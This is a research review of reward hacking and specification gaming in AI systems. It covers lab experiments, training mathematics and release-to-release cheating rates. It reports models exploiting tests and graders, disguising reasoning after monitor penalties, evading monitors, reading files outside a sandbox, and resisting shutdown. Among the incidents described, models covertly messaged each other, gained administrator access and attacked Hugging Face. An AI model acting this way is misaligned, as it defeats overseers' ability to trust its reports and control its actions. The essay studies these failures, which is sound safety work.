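Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that took fixed-length steps down a bowl-shaped surface toward its lowest point. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then followed its own predictions from new starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

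### The dispute over "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error incoherence is a poor guide to danger because it measures only a share of a model's error. A model that makes very few errors could have an error incoherence near 1 and still be very capable, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal. A commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so varied behavior can reflect skill.

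The definition causes a further problem for studying gaming. Suppose a model exploits the tests in a fraction e of its attempts at one task and does the task correctly the rest of the time. If an exploit counts as an error of 1, then

error = e, bias² = e², variance = e(1 − e),

and error incoherence is 1 − e. A model that cheats in 10 percent of its attempts has an error incoherence of 90 percent, even if it cheats deliberately and in the same way each time. If it learns to cheat less often, its error incoherence rises.

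Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that developers work to reduce total error, not to change its composition, so it is useful to know what the remaining failures look like. In his view, a model whose errors are mostly variance is less worrying because any wrong goals it pursues will differ between copies and over time. He argued that a deceptive model's hidden goal would show up as bias because the model would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome. But if a model acted on its goal only occasionally, its errors would be mostly variance, and if it behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it, they would find no error at all.

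Sohl-Dickstein also defended extrapolating from small models, since trends measured in AI have often held as systems grew. He conceded that the team wrote its blog post about the paper too hastily. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence is inconsistent, and that the effect of longer tasks is their most robust finding.

Both sides of the dispute are mainly concerned with models that develop goals nobody trained them to have. Gaming a proxy is a different problem, and the paper treats it separately by dividing bias into two parts:

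bias = (behavior − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

The researchers believe the second part of bias was negligible in their tests because the targets were close to what people wanted. If a proxy is badly wrong, they expect the second part to dominate as models improve, since better training removes variance and the first part of bias but not the second. Their results are therefore not evidence that longer reasoning protects against gaming, and the researchers conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

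### When the honest route gets harder

Gaming can also increase when the optimizer stays the same. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this by making three games harder for the same five models. It cut the number of guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two. It raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, from three to seven. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it raised the number of random moves used to scramble the board from 5 to 50.

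At every difficulty level, a model could find a file with the solution or use a bug in the game's code. In Wordle, for example, the game filled in the missing letters of a short guess from the secret word. For most pairs of model and game, the share of games in which the model used a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

The Tower of Hanoi shows why a harder task can make an exploit more attractive. Its rules forbid placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and moving n disks legally takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The bug allowed illegal placements, which reduce the minimum to 2n − 1. Cheating takes 5 moves instead of 7 with three disks, but 13 instead of 127 with seven. A model could therefore cheat on the large puzzle and play fairly on the small one, even if its ability and its willingness to cheat to save effort were the same for both.

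In a separate Wordle experiment, hacking became less common as the exploit became harder. The easiest version told the model where the solution file was, while harder versions hid the file among other folders or encrypted it. Two of the models read the file every time in the easiest version and never in the harder ones.

These hack rates somewhat overstate deliberate cheating, because opening the solution file counted as a hack even if the model was only exploring. The standard instructions didn't forbid opening files, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate, but not to zero.

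## What happens when a large model is lightly optimized?

The models that read the answer file in Wordle had no training on that game, so their skill at gaming it came from elsewhere. Measures of optimizer strength diverge most in such cases. A large model with little or no optimization on the proxy is a strong optimizer if strength means capacity, but a weak one if it means training steps, amount of search or distance from the base policy.

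Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned grid games into text to test small and large models in the same environments. In one game, a simplified boat race, the agent earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It is supposed to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Before any training on the game, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored near the bottom and showed no gap between visible and true reward. After reinforcement learning, they stepped back and forth. GPT-5-mini, a much more capable model, did this without any training on the game.

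The table adds two cases of heavy optimization. One is from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures. The other is the medical training by Mahmoud and colleagues, whose biggest policy is large only by comparison.

| | Light pressure on the proxy | Heavy pressure on the proxy |
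|---|---|---|
| Small model | Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, no training on the boat-race grid: low scores and no gap | Evolved creatures with simple neural networks, scored on speed: tall bodies that fall over |
| Large model | GPT-5-mini, no training on the same grid: steps back and forth over one arrow | Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, trained against a weak grader: undeserved share of new credit rises by about 25 points |

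Gaming can therefore occur without a large model or without heavy pressure. But a large, lightly optimized model doesn't always game. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which also had no training on the boat-race grid, completed laps.

### Small systems under heavy selection

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. In 1994 Karl Sims used one to evolve creatures made of connected blocks, along with the simple networks that moved their joints. He scored each creature on its average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for legs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over.

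Exploiting a flaw in a task can take less capacity than doing the task as intended. In one experiment, simulated agents had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The best agents had networks with almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one.

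In an experiment by Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved behavior that looks like deception. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop replicating when they appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs, and the organisms began to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, which let some of them pass. These organisms were tiny programs under heavy selection and had no ability to plan, yet the continuum claim places evading an evaluator near the top of its scale, among systems that plan.

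Some exploits appear quickly even in evolution. Robert Feldt expected a long search for software that could brake aircraft landing on a carrier, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The programs created forces too large for the simulator to store, which it sometimes recorded as zero. Lehman and colleagues also describe robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning toward it. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and far more of the possible designs produced it than produced the standard solution, which needs a delicate balance. How much selection it takes to find a behavior depends on how common that behavior already is.

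### How much selection does an exploit take?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, not to score well on a particular proxy. But the text includes people solving problems and people cheating on tests, so the base policy can already do some of both. Selection can therefore favor either behavior without having to create it.

Suppose the base policy produces an exploit in 1 of every 100 attempts. Selecting it takes −log₂(1/100), or 6.6 bits in Yudkowsky's sense, and a sample of 100 attempts contains it with probability

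1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

If the model has a one in a million chance of producing the exploit on each attempt, selecting it takes 19.9 bits, and 100 attempts have only about a 0.01 percent chance of including it. An even chance would require about 690,000 attempts. Better pretraining that raised the probability to one in 100 would reduce the selection needed by 13.3 bits, without anyone optimizing the proxy.

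Whether selection picks the exploit also depends on the honest solutions in the sample. The next table gives the chance that best-of-100 returns an exploit when each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being that exploit. All other answers score lower than both the exploit and the honest solution, and ties are broken at random.

| Probability of an honest solution per attempt | Exploit scores higher | Equal scores | Honest solution scores higher |
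|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 61% | 57% |

The exploit is a serious problem only when the proxy scores it higher, provided honest solutions are common. If they are rare, the exploit is usually selected even when the proxy scores honest solutions slightly higher, because most samples contain no honest solution. Taking fewer samples doesn't help much when the two score equally, because exploits outnumber honest solutions ten to one among the successes whether there are ten attempts or 100. Wang and colleagues make the related point that reducing optimization pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

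### The base model as a prior

The same balance appears in training with a KL penalty, where the formula for the ideal trained policy π* has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this training as updating a prior, the base policy π₀, to a posterior, π*.

A short calculation explains why, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the proof. Let r be the proxy score, β the weight of the penalty, and Z the constant that makes the posterior's probabilities, π₀ × exp(r/β)/Z, add up to 1. Then for any policy π,

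E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training maximizes the left side. On the right, the first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*.

For an exploit and an honest solution with base probabilities e and h, the odds after training are

(e/h) × exp((score of exploit − score of honest solution)/β).

Suppose e is 1 percent, h is 30 percent, and the exploit scores 1 while the honest solution scores 0.9. The exploit starts at odds of 1 to 30. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by 2.7, so honest solutions are still 11 times as common. With β = 0.02, it multiplies them by 148, and exploits become five times as common. Reaching even odds takes a factor of 30, or 4.9 bits of evidence. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million would need a factor of 300,000, or 18.2 bits, to reach even odds.

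With a strong penalty, the outcome therefore depends largely on what the model learned before training. As the penalty weakens, differences in score matter more. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however unlikely that output was at first.

Real training may stop far from this ideal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian result only as it converges. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward has tended to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

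### How few bits a reward supplies

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and others, estimates that reinforcement learning supplies about one bit of information per attempt at a problem, because each attempt ends in a single judgment. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each would then supply about 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million attempts, or about 5.3 million bits. By comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 can store around 30 trillion bits.

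Such small amounts of information can still change a model's behavior greatly. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained a 26-byte add-on with 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 percent, while training the same add-on to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

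Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit. The effect of a fixed amount of training therefore depends on the model, so capacity and training are hard to combine into a single number. These experiments rewarded correct final answers, so the small updates mostly taught the models to do the task. Updates that small might not have taught them an exploit as easily.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that so few bits are enough because they are all about the rewarded task, while most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to it. On this account, reinforcement learning can quickly strengthen behavior close to what the base model already does but couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

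*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* collects evidence for a similar view, that reinforcement learning mainly changes the odds of existing behavior. With around 1,000 attempts per problem, base models solved more problems at least once than versions trained with reinforcement learning, although the trained versions succeeded more often per attempt. Commenters replied that longer training has taught models to solve new problems, and that AlphaZero learned board games from scratch. The view is therefore more convincing for light training than for heavy training.

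One bit per episode is also a maximum. As Morris and colleagues note, a reward supplies only as much information as its entropy, which is low when almost every attempt gets the same reward. If an exploit is the only behavior that earns reward and has a probability of 1 in 100, each episode supplies 0.08 bits on average. If the probability is one in a million, each episode supplies 0.00002 bits, so the 320,000 episodes would supply about 7 bits in total, and the exploit would have a 73 percent chance of never occurring.

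### From a rare output to a habit

Best-of-n can return an exploit that occurs once. Reinforcement learning may need many more examples, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems, with a second AI model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted that the first exploit to take hold would be the one with the highest exposure:

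exposure = attempts per step × how often the model produces the exploit × how often the judge accepts it.

The model naturally produced only 19 such answers in 174,760. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per training step, and no exploit took hold within 300 steps. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced 60 to 76 of them with two kinds of exploit, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Exploits then took hold in all six reinforcement learning runs. The kind with the higher exposure always took hold first, even when the model produced it less often or the judge accepted it less often.

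In a larger set of runs with 14 kinds of exploit, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12 runs where any did. The exploit that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. Each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, so a rare lucky success was not enough.

How often the model could already solve a problem honestly made a large difference here too. Lyu and colleagues compared problems that the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts with problems it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

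The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If q is the share of the eight that the judge accepts, an accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An exploit that is the only accepted answer has a weight of 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, the exploit's weight falls to 0.5. Competent honest answers therefore weaken the reinforcement of exploits, even when the judge can't distinguish the two.

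An exploit's starting rate and acceptance rate don't fully determine whether or when a model starts to hack. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected when the same starting model began to hack, and that more attempts led to earlier hacking. In the mathematical model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), two systems can start with the same acceptance rate and the same share of hacks but end up behaving differently. Training also pushes the model away from rejected answers, which can make hacks more or less likely, depending on what the rejected answers have in common with the hacks.

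### Gaming with no training on the task

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to win against a powerful chess engine. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without being prompted. An agent could, for example, rewrite the file that stored the board position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to hack the game only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The agents had almost no chance of winning honestly, so even a modest inclination to cheat could account for most of their wins.

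The chess result doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Optimization pressure on the chess proxy was light, but reasoning models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning against proxies on other tasks. The comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that such training makes gaming more common.

Çağatan and Zhao point out the same problem with the commercial models in their grid games. In one boat race, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, and it kept doing so. But over many episodes, its true reward averaged 12.7 and its visible reward averaged 9.4, so the average proxy gap was not positive.

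The gap between visible and true reward was clearer in another grid game, where a shortcut crosses a hazardous tile and the visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but 13.4 of true reward. This may not have been deliberate gaming, because the prompt didn't explain the rewards or the safety rule, and a model that took the shortest path would get the same result. In the boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true reward from −9 to 22, so some of the apparent gaming was confusion about the task.

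A model can also respond to feedback within a conversation, without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, while another copy scored them and suggested improvements. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above those of human readers, and the human scores fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

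But another copy of the judge that hadn't seen the conversation gave the GPT-3.5 essays scores similar to the human scores, so the essays had not become good at fooling the judge in general. The judge probably became too generous as the conversation went on. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. The failure came from the evaluation loop as a whole, and the number of rounds alone doesn't explain it.

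Alexander Pan, who had led the study of nine flawed proxies, ran a related experiment with colleagues that same year. They had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic.

Feedback can mislead a model that started with the right answer. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test results and found that even recent models often changed their programs to fit. Treating the test results as correct would explain this as well as pursuing a high score would. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiments on agents that revise code, the proxy improved but the real task did not in 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up GPU code and 46.8 percent of attempts to improve other algorithms. These agents had no extra training on the proxy, but each revision added some selection for it.

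In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior. They noted low rates of hacking and a lack of confirmation under natural conditions, but assessed only two studies of reward hacking and no systems released after mid-2025.

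### Small training sets and what they teach

A small amount of training can also change behavior well outside the training tasks. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on about 1,000 examples of harmless gaming, such as poems and simple programs written to satisfy a flawed grading method. The models learned by imitation, with no reward. They then gamed other tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although the training examples contained neither behavior.

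In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread after reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model information about how to hack its rewards, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to hack, and it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage AI safety research.

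The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, which told the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked more than 99 percent of the time, but its misaligned behavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. One explanation is that pretraining had linked unauthorized cheating with other bad behavior, so rewarding the cheating strengthened both. When the prompt allowed hacking, a hack was no longer a sign of a model that breaks rules. The two versions were the same size and hacked at about the same rate in training, so nobody could have predicted the difference in their later behavior from either measure.

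## Do the different measures rise together in practice?

Experimenters can change a model's size, training or search separately, but commercial developers tend to increase all of them from one release to the next. The best defense of a single scale of optimizer strength starts from this fact. If the measures rise together, one number could predict how much a model games its proxies, even if it didn't identify the cause. Similarly, a child's age predicts the size of their vocabulary, although getting older doesn't itself teach them words.

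This defense covers only the systems that developers build, so an experiment that varies size alone can't refute it. A series of releases could refute it if the number kept rising but gaming didn't increase.

### Compute as a common unit

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is a natural choice for the number, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and sampling all use it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimate the compute for pretraining as

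C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. Generating a token takes only about 2N operations, because the model doesn't have to learn from it.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1.2 × 10²² operations for a model with N = 10 billion parameters, and each attempt at a task takes 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning takes about 8N operations per token, 2N to generate it and 6N to learn from it. The budget is then enough for any one of the following.

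| Use of the compute | What it buys | Selection for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 billion tokens of text | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 million attempts | Changes the model for all later tasks |
| Sampling on one task | Best of 60 million attempts | A median of about 26 bits on that task |
| Sampling on a million tasks | Best of 60 attempts on each | A median of about 6 bits on each task |

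Suppose that one attempt in a million produces an exploit that scores higher than any honest answer. If the developer spends the whole budget sampling on one task, the exploit will turn up about 60 times, and best-of-n will almost certainly return it. If the developer spreads the sampling over a million tasks, only about 60 of them will end in the exploit. Reinforcement learning will reward the exploit about 15 times, which is probably too few for it to take hold, since the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had earned at least 234 rewards by the time they did. Pretraining doesn't select for the exploit, though the new text could make it more or less common. The amount of compute can therefore predict gaming only if developers keep dividing it in much the same way.

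Compute is also an unreliable measure of ability. Ruan and colleagues compared 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes made with much the same recipe. Within a family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. But the line differed between families, so the same compute produced different levels of ability. To put all the models on one scale, they had to convert each model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

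### One factor behind many benchmarks

Ability itself may be a better scale than compute. Ruan and colleagues measured it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models. That sum, called the first component, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation across eight benchmarks, and the first three components together for about 97 percent. From the components of weaker models, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. On several tasks that small models can barely do, the components also predicted larger models' scores much better than compute did.

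A large first component means that the benchmarks are strongly correlated. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on a leaderboard from July 2026. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component would account for 81 percent of the variation in scores. Its actual share was 79 percent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

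Epoch AI, a research organization, combines 41 benchmarks into one capability index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models scored on several benchmarks. This lets people compare models that have no benchmark in common. The estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time, although the method uses no data on dates or compute.

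These results are good evidence for a common scale of benchmark performance, but weaker evidence for a common cause, because unrelated skills can all improve over the same years. As Epoch AI points out, models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which produces high correlations. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the time trend lowered that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. After this adjustment, compute added little.

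One number also leaves out some information. Zhu predicted models' scores on tests of professional and agentic work from one general factor and then from three. Using three factors gave slightly smaller errors with the best-fitting prediction methods, but larger errors with methods based on decision trees.

### Which safety measures follow capability?

A factor that predicts exam scores may not predict gaming. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test whether general capability predicts any given safety measure. They scored 26 chat models for general capability by taking the first principal component of their results on 12 benchmarks. They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on safety benchmarks, and repeated this using training compute instead of the score for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. A positive correlation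 with the capability score means that more capable models looked safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
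| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues were worried about developers who present gains in capability as progress on safety, so they looked for high positive correlations. But a strong negative correlation is just as useful for prediction. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so sycophancy correlated with general capability about as strongly as these benchmarks did with one another.

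When the proxy is a user's approval, sycophancy is a way to game it. Among these chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, as the common-factor defense predicts. The other rows show that the choice of measure matters a lot. Ren and colleagues tentatively separate knowledge of ethics, which improves with capability, from behavioral tendencies, which may not, but they warn that such distinctions don't replace measuring the correlation.

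### Gaming rates from release to release

Newer models are a harder test of the defense, because developers now know about reward hacking and try to reduce it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports June 2025 results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On one task, reward hacking occurred in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was still 80 percent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

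By April 2026, such instructions worked better on at least one model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier, less capable Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution.

| Impossible task | Prompt | Opus 4.6 hacked | Mythos Preview hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
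| Operating a computer | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in all four conditions, and the difference was larger when the prompt warned against hacking. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better obedience to that warning.

Later Claude models continued the trend on some measures. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that this model succeeded in cheating during reinforcement learning at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. When the answers to a coding task leaked, it used them without telling the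 user about as often as other earlier models did, but much less often than Claude Opus 5, which was worse on this measure than the models before and after it.

OpenAI's models seem to have moved the other way. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. It normally counts cheating as failure. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of 5.7 hours under this rule and 13 hours if cheating counted as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under the usual rule and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

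A few successes on very long tasks can raise a time horizon a lot, so the growing difference between the two estimates doesn't directly measure the growth in cheating. METR also notes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

We can't combine results from different tests into one trend, even for a single model. Opus 4.6 hacked in 24 to 45 percent of Anthropic's impossible tasks, but Rogero cites METR's finding that the model tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which covers METR's tests of several companies' models, found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In June, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at real software problems and judged that the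 model had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of its successes.

The developers reported several changes, but none of the reports isolates the effect of a single one. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that, much like an inoculation prompt, permit unintended strategies in buggy training environments. Anthropic also found that some environments had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the habit had spread to other environments. It removed the faulty environments only from later training runs, so their removal can't explain Mythos 5.1's low rate of cheating. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and avoided training against the model's written reasoning.

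Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and hacked less. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.4 and probably cheated more. A general capability score rises in both comparisons, so it doesn't predict whether gaming rises or falls. Rogero also describes the evidence on capability and gaming as mixed. For instance, Cursor found more gaming from more capable models, except OpenAI's, while SpecBench found smaller gaps in more capable models.

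Other kinds of misbehavior also vary from release to release. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave each model a simulated research project in which it had earlier objected to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in eight of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in two and Opus 4.8 in five. With so few runs, the difference between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could easily be chance, but the difference between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is too large for that.

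### Less gaming, or less detection?

A fall in a reported rate may come from better training or from gaming that is harder to detect, because

detected rate = true rate × chance of detection.

Suppose a model games its tasks 25 percent of the time and monitors catch 80 percent of these cases, so the detected rate is 20 percent. The detected rate drops to 5 percent if training reduces gaming to 6.25 percent, or if the model games as often as before but monitors catch only 20 percent of the cases.

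METR found the visible misbehavior of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch cheating, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. The model also mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Apollo Research findings reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without writing this down.

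Companies can miss even large-scale gaming for a long time. Rogero writes that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI learned of this in early July 2026, when the system crashed. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. They then attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the internet, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

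Impossible coding tasks can help separate the two explanations, because a model can pass them only by hacking, and a pass reveals the hack even if the model hides its reasons. Mythos Preview's lower hacking rate on these tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that its behavior on them really changed. However, it could have hacked less because it recognized the tasks as tests.

The rate for Mythos 5.1 during training is harder to interpret. It counts successful cheating, so it would fall if Anthropic closed loopholes, even if the model tried just as hard to cheat. In some evaluations the model was also better than any earlier one at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it had unusually good control over its written reasoning. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The model may not use this ability to hide misbehavior, but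 a model without it could not have hidden much.

Fewer alarms from a monitor are weak evidence of less hacking if the developer trained the model against that monitor. Research by Baker and colleagues, which Rogero cites, found that penalizing models for suspicious reasoning can teach them to disguise the reasoning and keep hacking. Anthropic says that, except where it notes otherwise, its alignment tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training. But outside testers found that the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic's own tests had missed this.

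The overlap between two independent detectors can be used to estimate how many hacks both missed. Suppose a monitor flags 60 hacks, human reviewers flag 40, and 30 are on both lists. The monitor caught 30 of the reviewers' 40, which suggests that it catches three quarters of all hacks. There are then probably about 80 in total, of which both missed about ten. If only six were on both lists, the estimated total would be 400. But a hack hidden well enough to fool the monitor may fool the reviewers too, in which case the true total is higher.

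Low failure rates can also reflect where researchers looked. Lynch and colleagues developed their scenarios by searching for failures in particular models, and they warn that another model may have a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

On this evidence, training has probably reduced some kinds of hacking in Claude models, at least on tests where a hack can't be hidden. It is much less certain that total gaming has fallen. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule out that models have become better at evading detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

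### Why the correlation can break

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds as long as developers keep improving everything.

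Some evidence suggests that whether the measures rise together depends on what developers choose to prioritize. Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a second component, which barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models. This fits Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents.

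A change in training methods may also have weakened the general factor for a time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among models released after reasoning training arrived in September 2024. A second component seemed to separate tests that reward long chains of reasoning from tests that reward broad recall, which would mean search and knowledge had stopped rising together. However, the two groups contained only eight and four models, and Zhu found a strong general factor in a much larger set of newer models.

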